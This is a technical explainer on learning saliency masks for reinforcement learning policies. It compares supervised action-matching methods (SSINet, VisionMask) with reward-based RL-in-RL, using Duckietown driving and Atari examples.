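# Learning saliency masks for reinforcement learning policies from reward

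## Policies, observations and saliency masks

A saliency mask is an array of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of an image, that marks the parts of the image a trained neural network relies on. Multiplying the image by the mask keeps the pixels where the mask is near 1 and blacks out those where it is near 0. If the network's output stays nearly the same, the remaining pixels may be the ones it was using.

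Researchers apply such masks to policies, the networks that reinforcement learning trains by trial and error to play a game or drive a robot. They usually learn the mask by supervision, so that the policy takes the same actions on the masked image as on the full one. Fewer learn it by reinforcement learning, so that the policy earns the same reward on both images. Slightly different actions often earn the same reward, so the two methods can produce different masks.

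### A simulated car in Duckietown

Duckietown is a model town for small robot cars. *Duckietown Environments for OpenAI Gym*, by Chevalier-Boisvert, Golemo and colleagues (2018), is a simulator of it, with loops of road, turns, intersections and obstacles. At each time step the simulator outputs one camera image, 120 pixels high and 160 wide, with three colour values per pixel. The program driving the car returns a forward velocity and a steering angle, both between −1 and 1, with positive angles steering left. The simulator then moves the car, draws the next image and gives a score for the step. The episode ends when the car strays too far from the drivable road or the step limit runs out.

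Reinforcement learning has a name for each of these pieces. The *state* is the whole situation inside the simulator, including the car's position and heading and every obstacle. The *observation* is the part of the state that the driving program receives, which in Duckietown is the camera image. The pair of numbers is the *action*, and the score is the *reward*. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action or a probability distribution over actions, and here is always a neural network. Papers on saliency mostly call the image the state and write it as s, and the formulas below also use s. The difference between state and observation sometimes matters. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so researchers often stack several recent frames into one observation.

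The simulator's default reward is higher the closer the car is to a curve running along the right-hand lane, and the better its heading lines up with that curve. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward in their Duckietown experiments as having a term for speed, a term for keeping to the right side of the lane, and a penalty for obstacles and for forbidden ground such as the grass. They do not give numbers for the terms. A similar reward does appear as a formula in the work of Almási, Moni and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World*. While the car is in the right lane, it earns

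reward = 10 · speed · alignment − 100 · distance + 400 · collision penalty

where alignment is the dot product of the car's heading with the direction of the lane, and distance runs from the centre of the lane. Take a car with speed 0.3, pointing straight along the lane and 0.02 from its centre, with nothing nearby to hit. It earns 3 − 2 = 1 for that step. At a distance of 0.04 it would earn −1. Leaving the track earns −40.

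The simulator computes the reward from the car's true position, without using any pixels, while the policy has to infer that position from white and yellow paint in a camera image. A mask over the image is therefore a claim about how the policy uses the image, even when the mask is learned from reward.

One step's reward is a poor guide to good driving, because a car can collect several good rewards on its way to the grass. The quantity that training maximises is the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from some step t onward:

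Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the value Almási and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definitions of three further quantities based on expected return. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from s if the car follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the car first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that situation. Most small steering corrections have an advantage close to zero on an empty straight road, but some have a very large advantage when there is a stalled truck ahead.

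### Policy gradients and PPO

During training, a policy usually samples its actions. For a given image, the network might output a mean steering angle and a spread, which define a bell curve from which the program draws an angle. Policy-gradient training then adjusts the weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and the others less so. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual estimate of the gradient as the average over sampled steps of ∇ log π(a | s) · Â, where Â is an estimate of the advantage. If the car steered left by 0.2 and the return was above V(s), Â is positive, and the update makes steering left by about 0.2 more probable on similar images. The reward enters only as a number that scales the gradient, so researchers can train a mask from reward without differentiating the simulator.

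Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, limits how far a single batch of experience can move the policy. It uses the ratio ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s), which compares an action's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. PPO maximises the average of min(ρ·Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â), where Â is the estimated advantage and ε is typically 0.2. With that value, the objective stops growing once an action with a positive advantage has become 1.2 times as probable, and for an action with a negative advantage it gains nothing from a ratio below 0.8. Because the objective takes the minimum, a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. The advantage estimates rely on a *critic*, a network trained by squared error to predict V(s). Each estimate is the sum of discounted rewards over a stretch of driving, plus the critic's discounted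 estimate for the last state, minus its estimate for the first. Each iteration runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, computes the advantages and makes several passes of gradient updates over that batch before collecting a new one. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39.

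### Saliency from gradients and from blurring

A saliency map gives each pixel a number for how strongly the network's output depends on that pixel, and people usually view it as a heat map over the image. The two older ways of computing a saliency map need no training beyond the network's own.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed saliency maps from gradients in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Near a given image, a network's output is approximately a linear function of the pixels, and the weights are the derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels, so a map required only a single backward pass. Wang and colleagues applied the method to a reinforcement learning network that played the driving game Enduro and computed value and advantage in separate streams. The value stream was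 sensitive to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream had little sensitivity to the image unless a car was immediately in front.

Gradient maps can look sensible, but they tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out a worse problem in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. For a linear model f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, the gradient is w for every image, so an empty road and a road with a truck on it get the same map. Deep networks are not linear, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes to scattered pixels, which may move the output a lot without corresponding to anything a camera could record.

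Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore chose the change themselves. They blurred a small patch of the frame and measured how much the policy's output moved. For a patch centred on pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

s′ = s ⊙ (1 − b) + blur(s) ⊙ b

where ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and b is a smooth bump, near 1 at (i, j) and falling to 0 around it. The score for that location is

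S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(s) − u(s′)‖²

where u(s) is the list of numbers the policy network computes just before it converts them into action probabilities. Replacing u by the critic's estimate V gives a second map, for the value function. They scored one location in every 5-by-5 patch, which on their 80-by-80 frames means 256 blurred copies per frame. For the Duckietown car, u would be the velocity and steering outputs, and one would expect blurring the white line on the right to shift the steering far more than blurring the sky.

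One policy studied by Greydanus and colleagues beat the built-in Pong opponent over 95% of the time. Surprisingly, as the ball approached the policy's paddle, the saliency map highlighted the paddle and barely highlighted the ball. They concluded that the policy was exploiting a fully predictable opponent, which nobody could have seen just by watching it win. Researchers came to rely on such maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), a survey of these uses, counts 46 claims about the behaviour of trained agents, across 11 papers, that cite saliency maps as evidence.

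Blurring one patch at a time can miss important regions when the policy can use one in place of another. Suppose a policy can steer a car by either the left or the right lane marking. Blurring either one alone changes little because the other is still visible, so both appear unimportant. To detect their importance, a method has to consider many regions together, as a mask does.

### Masks and mask networks

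A mask m assigns every pixel a value between 0 and 1. The *masked observation* is

s̃ = m(s) ⊙ s

with the same mask value applied to all three colours of a pixel. For the Duckietown camera that makes 19,200 mask values for 57,600 colour values.

Multiplying a pixel by zero turns it black, and black can be meaningful. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that the important feature in the Atari game Tennis was itself black, so masking left it unchanged. They solved this by adding a small value to every pixel before masking. A fill colour can also introduce a misleading feature. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) give the example of a region filled with plain green, which an image classifier may take for grass. Blending in a blurred copy of the image instead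 of a flat colour makes such problems rarer but removes less information.

A mask of all ones leaves the observation unchanged and so doesn't show which pixels matter, which is why every method needs some way to favour small masks. Fong and Vedaldi searched for a mask that minimises λ‖m‖₁ − f(s̃), where f is the output to preserve, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and λ sets the penalty for keeping a pixel. (They also searched for the smallest region whose removal destroys the output.) The search starts afresh for each image and took 300 gradient steps in their implementation, so an episode of 500 camera frames would need 150,000 steps.

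Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network, the *mask network*, to output the mask. They showed it 250,000 photographs and adjusted its weights until its masks scored well on average. It then needed only one forward pass for each new image and could handle more than a hundred images a second. Their other argument for it was that fitting a mask to a single image leaves thousands of values free, so the search often finds faint patterns that exploit quirks of the classifier and have little to do with its normal behaviour. A mask network has to use the same weights for every image, which makes such patterns harder to learn, although Dabkowski and Gal concede that they remain possible. A mask network also adds a new source of error, because on a stretch of road unlike anything in its training data, it may produce a bad mask for a policy that is driving well.

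For policies, the speed makes it practical to measure the *masked return*, which is the total reward the car collects when it drives whole episodes on masked observations. Measuring this with per-image search would be very slow.

### Frozen policies and built-in attention

All of this assumes a *frozen policy*, one that has finished training and whose weights stay fixed during the study. Shi and colleagues placed a mask network in front of a frozen policy and trained the network to leave the policy's actions unchanged. Yang and colleagues used the same setup with reward as the training target.

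The alternative is to build the mask into the policy before training starts. Mott, Zoran and colleagues did this for 57 Atari games in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019). Their network turns each frame into a grid of features, computes a set of weights over the grid that sum to one, and passes on only the weighted sum, so a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the action. The restriction did not reduce performance, as the median score was 407% of the human level, against 285% for a feedforward network without attention. To check that the weights influenced behaviour, they pasted a picture of an enemy fish into the game Seaquest at a moment when fish never appear. The attention moved to the fish and the player's submarine fired at it. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) also builds in attention, using a single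 mask on the grounds that several at once can give inconsistent pictures.

An advantage of built-in attention is that the policy computes its action using the displayed weights. However, Mott and colleagues warn that their maps may not fully show what information the policy uses. Their weights apply to processed features, and a feature at one location can carry information from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames.

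Attention also doesn't help someone who wants to know what an already trained driving policy uses. Adding attention means changing the architecture and retraining, which produces a different policy that may rely on different things. A separate mask network leaves the original weights unchanged. But the frozen policy was not trained on images with half the road blacked out, so its behaviour on masked observations may differ from its normal driving for reasons unrelated to which pixels are missing.

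## Masks trained to reproduce the policy's actions

Yang and colleagues call the usual, supervised way of training a mask network *action matching*. The network learns masks that leave the frozen policy's actions unchanged. They also apply the name to gradient and blurring methods, because those judge a pixel by its effect on the action, but only mask networks are trained to make the policy's actions with and without the mask agree. The policy's own actions serve as the labels, so nobody has to label images.

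### SSINet

Shi and colleagues called their mask network the self-supervised interpretable network, or SSINet. They required two properties of its masks. "Maximum behavior resemblance" means that π(s̃ₜ) ≈ π(sₜ) at every step t of an episode that the frozen policy drives. "Minimum region retaining" means that the sum of the mask's values is as small as possible. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still characterises the method by these properties. Each is trivial to satisfy alone, with a mask of all ones or all zeros, so the loss for an image adds them together:

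L = ½‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖² + α‖m‖₁

The number α sets the penalty for keeping a pixel. For the Duckietown car, π(s) is the velocity and the steering angle. For an Atari game, it is the list of action probabilities, so the mask has to preserve the whole distribution, including the probabilities of unlikely actions.

Shi and colleagues set α to 0.04. Their code presumably averages the mask values to compute ‖m‖₁, because their masks keep whole lane markings. If it summed all 19,200 values, a mask of all ones would add 768 to the loss, while the action term can never exceed 4, so training would black out nearly everything. With averaging, keeping the entire image adds 0.04 and keeping 1% of it adds 0.0004. If dropping some pixels moves the steering from 0.20 to 0.23, the action term rises by ½ · 0.03² = 0.00045, so the change lowers the loss if it removes a little over 1% of the image. Because the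 difference is squared, a steering change ten times as large adds 100 times as much, 0.045, which is more than the penalty for keeping every pixel.

The mask network has an encoder, which reduces the image to a small grid of features, and a decoder, which expands the grid into a full-size mask. Shi and colleagues adapted U-Net, an image segmentation design in which the decoder also receives the encoder's finer intermediate features. These features help keep the mask's edges sharp. A final sigmoid puts every mask value between 0 and 1.

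The encoder is the frozen policy's own feature extractor, the layers that process the image before a small two-layer network chooses the action. Only the decoder is trained. Shi and colleagues reused the encoder because it speeds up training, lowers the risk of overfitting and keeps the mask compatible with the policy. An object that does not affect the policy's features therefore cannot influence the mask. However, the decoder can use any features that the policy computes but its last two layers ignore.

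Training has two stages:

1. Shi and colleagues train the driving policy with PPO for 500,000 frames and then freeze it. The frozen policy drives and records 50,000 pairs of an image and the action it took.
2. They train the decoder on the recorded pairs. Each image passes through the encoder and decoder to give a mask, and the masked observation then passes through the frozen policy to give an action. The loss compares this action with the recorded one.

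The second stage makes 30 passes over the data in batches of 32, which comes to about 47,000 updates.

On the lane-following task, the masks kept the white edge line and the dashed yellow centre line. In Tennis they kept the players, the net and the ball. The policy chose almost the same actions on masked observations as on the originals. Shi and colleagues also ran the policy for whole episodes on masked observations, and it usually earned at least as much reward as on full images.

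### How the gradient reaches the mask

The decoder can learn from recorded images because every operation between the mask and the loss is differentiable. Write mₚ for the mask value at pixel p and sₚ,c for the pixel's value in colour channel c. The masked pixel is mₚ · sₚ,c, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂mₚ = Σₖ (πₖ(s̃) − πₖ(s)) · Σ_c (∂πₖ/∂s̃ₚ,c) · sₚ,c + α

where k runs over the policy's outputs (with an averaged penalty, the last term is α divided by the number of pixels). The first factor is the error in the action. The derivative ∂πₖ/∂s̃ₚ,c is the policy's sensitivity to that pixel, which ordinary backpropagation through the frozen network computes without changing the network's weights. The last factor is the brightness of the pixel itself.

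Suppose the current mask dims the white line on the right, so the car steers 0.1 too far to the right. If brightening the line would correct the steering, the product is negative at those pixels, and gradient descent raises the mask there. When the two actions agree, the action term is zero and only α, from the penalty, remains. It lowers all the mask values until the action starts to change. Training settles where the action term and the penalty balance. Black objects cause trouble because the action term is zero wherever sₚ,c is zero, so only the penalty affects the mask there, and it erases the pixel.

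Training a mask to match the policy's actions doesn't require the simulator, because the target π(s) is already on disk and computing π(s̃) takes one pass through the policy. Yang and colleagues point out that this shortcut is unavailable for rewards, because the environment computes them in a way that is unknown to the learner and not differentiable. Action matching also provides much more feedback, since a single Duckietown frame yields a separate correction for each of 19,200 mask values, while the simulator returns one number per step.

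### VisionMask

SSINet gives one mask per image. That mask may show what a game-playing policy needs to see to move left, but it gives little indication of why the policy moved left instead of jumping. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a network called VisionMask to output a separate mask for each available action. They argue that a well-trained image classifier usually gives the wrong labels probabilities near zero, while a policy often gives another action almost as high a probability as the one it chooses. So it is also useful to know which parts of the image support the other action.

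With K actions the network outputs masks m₁ to m_K, and each mask has a complement, 1 − mᵢ. VisionMask replaces the removed pixels with a reference image r, usually the game's background, instead of turning them black:

sᵢ = s ⊙ mᵢ + r ⊙ (1 − mᵢ)

Swapping mᵢ and 1 − mᵢ gives the complement image, which shows only what the mask left out. The frozen policy processes all 2K images. Let zᵢⱼ be the score it gives action j on image sᵢ, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and let a be the action it chose on the full image. Apart from a constant factor, the two main terms of the loss are

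L_pos = −log( exp(zₐₐ) / Σⱼ exp(zₐⱼ) )

L_neg = −log( exp(zₐₐ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢₐ) )

L_pos is ordinary action matching. It is small when the policy still chooses action a after the image is masked for a. L_neg compares the masks with each other, and is small when the mask for a supports a more strongly than the other masks do.

For example, a policy might choose left in a game with the actions left, straight and right. If the scores for these actions on the image masked for left are 2, 1 and 0, the probability of left is 0.67 and L_pos is 0.41. L_neg depends on the score for left on each of the three masked images. If that score is 2 on the image masked for left, 2 on the image masked for straight and 1 on the image masked for right, the softmax share of the image masked for left is only 0.42, and L_neg is 0.86. The mask for straight evidently still includes whatever makes the policy go left,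 and the gradient of L_neg pushes the mask to exclude it.

Two further terms restrict the masks. The feature-wise loss is the negative entropy of the policy's action probabilities on the complement images, averaged over masks and actions. It is lowest when all actions are equally likely, so it penalises a mask that leaves useful evidence outside. The area loss is the average over masks of |mean(mᵢ) − a_max|, where a_max is a target area, 0.1 by default. Zuo and colleagues want the mask of a rejected action to be able to shrink to nothing, but the formula as printed also penalises masks smaller than a_max. With the default target, the area loss is 0.1 for an all-zero mask and 0.9 for a mask of all ones.

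The masks for rejected actions get weaker training. No loss term requires the mask for "jump" to make the policy jump on a frame where it moved left. The network learns what a jump mask should contain from frames where the policy did jump, and must generalize to frames where it didn't.

### Results on six games

Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on Super Mario Bros., three Atari games (Enduro, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man), the 3D shooter VizDoom and a motorway simulator, Highway-env. They used publicly available PPO policies for Mario and the Atari games, and trained the other two policies themselves. The data sets ranged from 9,693 image-action pairs for Mario to 19,925 for Highway-env. They used 80% of each data set for training and 10% for testing.

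They measure accuracy as the share of test images on which the policy chooses the same action with and without the mask. For the insertion score, they start from the background and restore pixels in order of mask value, recording the probability of the chosen action as they go. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so it is high when the top-ranked pixels are enough to restore the action. The comparison methods included Explainer, an earlier mask network for image classifiers, and the patch-blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

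| Environment | Accuracy, VisionMask | Accuracy, Explainer | Accuracy, patch blurring | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9 | 92.2 | 16.9 | 67.6 | 49.0 |
| Enduro | 98.7 | 90.2 | 27.4 | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 95.3 | 44.6 | 34.3 | 30.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 | 97.6 | 46.1 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 | 84.2 | 75.2 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
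| Highway-env | 98.1 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

VisionMask has the best accuracy in every environment, which is not too surprising, because L_pos trains it for almost exactly that. Patch blurring does nothing to ensure that the highlighted patches are together sufficient for the action. Insertion is a fairer test, since none of the methods trains on it directly. On insertion, VisionMask is far ahead on Mario but leads by only 0.2 to 4.3 points elsewhere. On the reverse test, which deletes the top-ranked pixels first, it does best in every environment except Mario.

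High accuracy can also hide failures on rare actions. If a policy repeats a few actions most of the time, a mask can score well on accuracy while failing to reproduce many of the rare actions, which may be those a user most wants to understand. The published paper gives no figures on these failures, but an earlier version by Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), which used a different loss, reported F1 scores. These combine precision and recall, and were averaged over actions so that a rare action counted as much as a common one. That version had an accuracy of 95% on Seaquest and 91% on Mario, but F1 scores of only 0.47 and 0.70.

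Zuo and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which of them mattered on Mario. With only L_pos and L_neg, the insertion score was 56.7. Adding the feature-wise loss barely changed it (56.5), and adding the area loss raised it to 67.6. Replacing VisionMask's segmentation network, DeepLabv3, with U-Net had about as large an effect as the area loss, cutting the score from 67.5 to 56.8. Changing the reference image, so that removed pixels were filled with black instead of background, lowered the score to 51.7. The contrast between actions therefore probably does not explain all of VisionMask's lead over Explainer.

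In VisionMask's user study, 63 people saw nine game situations, each with the chosen action and the method's map. Over 89% found the maps helpful for understanding the policy's decisions. According to the appendix to the longer version of the paper, the yes-or-no question was whether the map matched the participant's own understanding and seemed reasonable. A map can get a yes by highlighting what a human player would look at, even if the policy doesn't use it. Participants saw no maps from other methods, so the study can't show that VisionMask's are more helpful.

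Editing the game image provides better evidence. In one Mario scene, the policy moved left and VisionMask highlighted a piranha plant. When Zuo and colleagues painted over the plant, the policy jumped right instead. Painting over a shark in Seaquest stopped the submarine from firing. In another Mario scene, removing a brick wall that the mask highlighted changed the action, while removing the ground behind Mario, as a control, did not. These edits test the policy directly, but they are selected examples, and nobody has reported how often such an edit fails.

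### Costs and access

Action matching needs little data. SSINet used 50,000 frames, a tenth of what the driving policy needed for training, and VisionMask used fewer. The method can use logged frames and needs no reward function. It works equally well on a bad policy, since the target is whatever action the policy took. Yang and colleagues, who criticise action matching on other grounds, accept that the features it finds help users predict the policy's next action.

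The main requirement is access to the policy's gradients. Zuo and colleagues describe VisionMask as model-agnostic, and it does work with different architectures, but its training backpropagates through the frozen policy. Someone who can only send images to a deployed policy and see its actions cannot train a mask this way. After training, VisionMask needs only the image and the chosen action to produce a mask, while SSINet also needs the policy's encoder.

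### Errors that build up when the masked policy acts

All the training images come from episodes in which the frozen policy acted on full observations. Suppose the car drives on masked observations, and on one frame it steers slightly too far right. The next image is taken a little closer to the edge of the road. The mask network was trained on fewer such images, so its mask may be slightly worse, and the car may drift further. After a few seconds, the camera could show a view that appears nowhere in the 50,000 pairs.

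Imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from demonstrations, has the same difficulty. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls it covariate shift. The learner's deviations lead it to states that are rare in the expert's data, where it deviates more. In mask training, the expert is the frozen policy given full images, and the learner is the same policy given masked images.

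*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on the reward lost to imitation mistakes. Suppose the learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε on the expert's states, and each step can lose at most 1 unit of reward. A mistake can happen at any of T steps and, in the worst case, spoils all the steps that follow, so the learner can lose up to about T²ε more reward than the expert over an episode. With ε = 0.001 and T = 500, the bound is 250, whereas mistakes without lasting consequences would lose about 0.5. VisionMask's 95.9% accuracy on Mario corresponds to ε = 0.041. For episodes longer than about 24 steps, the bound then exceeds the most reward an episode can lose, so it guarantees nothing.

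Imitating a policy that steers may be harder than imitating one that chooses between buttons. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. With discrete actions, it grows at most polynomially. The exponential growth can occur even when the system naturally recovers from small disturbances, if the learner is smooth and deterministic and has only the expert's data. A driving policy behind a mask network is close to that kind of learner, but the theorem concerns specially constructed systems, and errors may grow much more slowly in a Duckietown lane.

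These are worst cases, and copying often works well in practice. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an easy regime in which the learner can represent the expert exactly and enough data drives the error to zero. Mask training without a sparsity penalty is in this regime, because a mask of all ones reproduces the frozen policy exactly. With the penalty, it no longer is, because some action error becomes worth accepting for a sparser mask, and a higher α leaves more error for the car to accumulate.

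The evidence on actual masks is limited. SSINet's masked policy completed its episodes well on most maps, so its errors cannot have built up badly there. It did worse on two maps. Shi and colleagues describe a left-hand corner surrounded by grass and a lake, unlike anything on the training map. At that corner, the highlighted area drifted from the white edge line to the lake and the grass, and the car got stuck. They attribute this to the policy losing track of the relevant features, but the decoder had never trained on such a corner either, so the mask may have been wrong. VisionMask's published scores all come from single recorded frames, so they do not show whether its masked policy could finish a level of Mario.

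Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy for imitation learning called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added to the data. Collecting the extra answers from a human expert takes a lot of work. For a mask it would take almost none, because the expert is a network that can process any image, but the researcher would again need a running simulator. Shi and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues instead recorded their data once, before training the mask.

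Even with DAgger, the loss would measure only the difference between actions. A steering change of 0.03 adds 0.00045 to SSINet's loss whether the road ahead is empty or blocked by a stalled truck.

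## Masks trained by reinforcement learning to preserve reward

Yang and colleagues also start from a steering difference of 0.03, using an example in which a car avoids an oncoming car by moving left by 0.12 but would have earned the same reward by moving left by 0.15. They count the two actions as one behaviour. A mask that has to reproduce the 0.12 exactly may keep parts of the image needed only to distinguish 0.12 from 0.15. Their method, RL-in-RL (for "RL interpreting RL"), trains the mask so that the policy's action on the masked observation earns the same reward as its original action.

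### The mask network as part of a new policy

For an image s, the frozen policy chooses a = π(s) from the full observation and ã = π(s̃) from the masked one. The mask changes only what the policy receives, so the simulator is in the same state in both cases and returns the rewards R(s, a) and R(s, ã). Reward matching means making the difference between these rewards small.

Training in the style of SSINet would need the derivative of that gap with respect to the action, which the simulator does not provide. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the comparison into the environment. They treat the mask network and the frozen policy together as one new policy,

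π̃(s) = π(s ⊙ m(s))

and give it a new reward,

r̃(s, ã) = −D(R(s, a), R(s, ã))

where D is the squared difference. (In one place they name the Euclidean distance instead, which for single numbers is the absolute difference.) The new reward is 0 when both actions earn the same and negative otherwise. If the original action earns 1, a masked action that earns 0.8 gets −0.04, however close the two steering angles are. Reinforcement learning can then maximise r̃ by trial and error, as it would any other reward.

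A mask of all ones earns the maximum, so the full objective includes a sparsity penalty:

J = E[r̃(s, ã)] − α‖m(s)‖₁

As in SSINet, the encoder is the frozen policy's own feature extractor and only the decoder learns. The training loop has four steps:

1. Reset the simulator and take its first image, s₀.
2. Compute the mask, multiply it into the image, and pass the result through the frozen policy to get ã₀.
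3. Get the rewards for ã₀ and for the original action a₀ from the same state, compute r̃₀, and store s₀, ã₀ and r̃₀.
4. After a batch of these samples, update the decoder with PPO to increase J, then start again.

Every episode therefore lasts one step, with a reset after each action. If the car kept driving after ã₀, it would soon reach a position where the frozen policy would not have taken it, and even a small change of position alters pixels throughout the next image. The two rewards would then come from different states, so the difference between them would no longer measure the effect of the mask.

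It also creates a gap in the published algorithm, which, as written, trains the mask network only on the first image of each episode. These images vary in Duckietown, which can place the car at a random spot on the road. But an Atari game starts on nearly the same screen every time, and a network trained only on that screen would learn little about the rest of the game. Yang and colleagues show sensible Atari masks from the middle of play, so their code presumably starts episodes from states that the frozen policy reached while playing.

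### Matching several steps of reward

One step's reward is a weak test of steering. Consider a car at speed 0.3 under the driving reward of Almási and colleagues, and suppose each step lasts a thirtieth of a second. If the car points 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) off its line, it drifts only 0.0005 in one step, which changes the reward by about 0.05. If it kept that heading for a full second, it would be 0.015 off the line and losing 1.5 of reward per step.

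Yang and colleagues therefore also define a version that compares K steps of discounted reward:

r̃ᴷₜ = −D( Σᵢ₌₀ᴷ⁻¹ γⁱ R(sₜ₊ᵢ, aₜ₊ᵢ), R(sₜ, ãₜ) + Σⱼ₌₁ᴷ⁻¹ γʲ R(s′ₜ₊ⱼ, a′ₜ₊ⱼ) )

The first sum covers the frozen policy driving normally. The second starts with the masked action ãₜ, which leads to a new state s′ₜ₊₁. From there the frozen policy acts on full observations again, so a′ₜ₊ⱼ = π(s′ₜ₊ⱼ). With K = 1 this is the original method, and with K equal to the episode length it compares whole returns.

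Only the first action in the second sum comes from a masked observation. The K-step reward therefore measures how much one masked decision costs when the policy can see everything afterwards. This is closely related to the advantage. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to parts of a model's reasoning, states the general identity: an action's advantage is the average amount by which its return beats that of another first action sampled from the policy, provided the policy makes all later choices in both cases. For a deterministic frozen policy in a deterministic simulator, that other action is always π(s). With the squared distance and K covering the whole episode, the reward becomes

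r̃ᴷ = −A(s, ã)²

so the best masks are those that lead to actions with an advantage of zero. This is a different target from the masked return, because no RL-in-RL training episode contains two masked decisions in a row. The training therefore never encounters the accumulated errors that affect action matching.

When Yang and colleagues tried K = 10 in Duckietown, the masks still marked the white lines, but further up the road. This is consistent with a longer window giving more weight to what the car is about to reach, although the evidence is a few example images.

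### The gradient

The expected reward for one image, with a finite set of actions, is Σₐ π(a | s̃) r̃(s, a). The decoder's weights θ affect it only through the masked observation s̃, because r̃(s, a) is a fixed number once the state and the action are given. Differentiating gives

∇θ Σₐ π(a | s̃) r̃(s, a) = Σₐ r̃(s, a) ∇θ π(a | s̃) = Σₐ π(a | s̃) r̃(s, a) ∇θ log π(a | s̃)

where the last step uses ∇π = π · ∇log π. The final sum is an average over actions drawn from the policy. So it is enough to sample an action, observe its reward and compute r̃ · ∇θ log π(a | s̃). This is the score-function gradient, and it needs only the value of the reward.

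The log-probability is a differentiable function of the masked image, so the chain rule carries the gradient back through the frozen policy to the mask value at each pixel p:

∂ log π(a | s̃)/∂mₚ = Σ_c (∂ log π(a | s̃)/∂s̃ₚ,c) · sₚ,c

where c runs over the colour channels. Ordinary backpropagation through the decoder does the rest. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, prove that this combination is valid in general. A sampled variable contributes a score-function term for every weight that affects its distribution through differentiable operations, and whatever comes after the sample may be discontinuous or even unknown. The sparsity penalty depends on the weights without any sampling in between, so it contributes its ordinary derivative and adds no sampling noise.

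For a steering angle drawn from a bell curve with mean μ(s̃) and fixed spread σ, the gradient at one pixel is

∂J/∂mₚ = E[ (r̃ − b) · (a − μ(s̃))/σ² · Σ_c (∂μ/∂s̃ₚ,c) · sₚ,c ] − α

With an averaged penalty, α is again divided by the number of pixels. The sum over c also appears in the gradient for action matching, where it multiplies the known error in the action. Here it multiplies a noisy estimate of which way the action should move. If the car happened to steer further left than μ and its reward matched better than expected, the update brightens the pixels that turn the policy left. The factor sₚ,c remains, so a black object still gets no gradient from the reward term.

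The baseline b is a prediction of r̃ that does not depend on the sampled action. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the score ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that it can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Since r̃ is never above 0, without a baseline a perfect match would produce no update, and every other sampled action would become less probable. With a baseline, a perfect match is better than predicted, so the sampled action becomes more probable.

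PPO's critic supplies the baseline. The frozen policy's critic had been trained to predict driving returns, so Yang and colleagues retrained its last layer to predict r̃. PPO's ratio ρ compares the probability of ã before and after the mask changes, while the policy's weights stay the same. Like SSINet and VisionMask, the method still needs the frozen policy's gradients.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy chooses between left and right, and its image has one relevant feature with mask value m. Let

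P(right) = sigmoid(4m) = 1/(1 + e⁻⁴ᵐ)

With the feature fully visible, P(right) is 0.98, so the original action is "right". It earns 1 and "left" earns 0. The matching reward is then 0 for "right" and −1 for "left", and with α = 0.1 the objective is

J(m) = −(1 − P(right)) − 0.1m

Its derivative is 4 · P(right) · P(left) − 0.1. Setting this to zero gives P(right) · P(left) = 0.025, so P(right) = 0.974 and m ≈ 0.91. Above that value, raising m increases the penalty more than it improves matching. The difference is tiny, since J is −0.117 at m ≈ 0.91 and −0.118 at m = 1.

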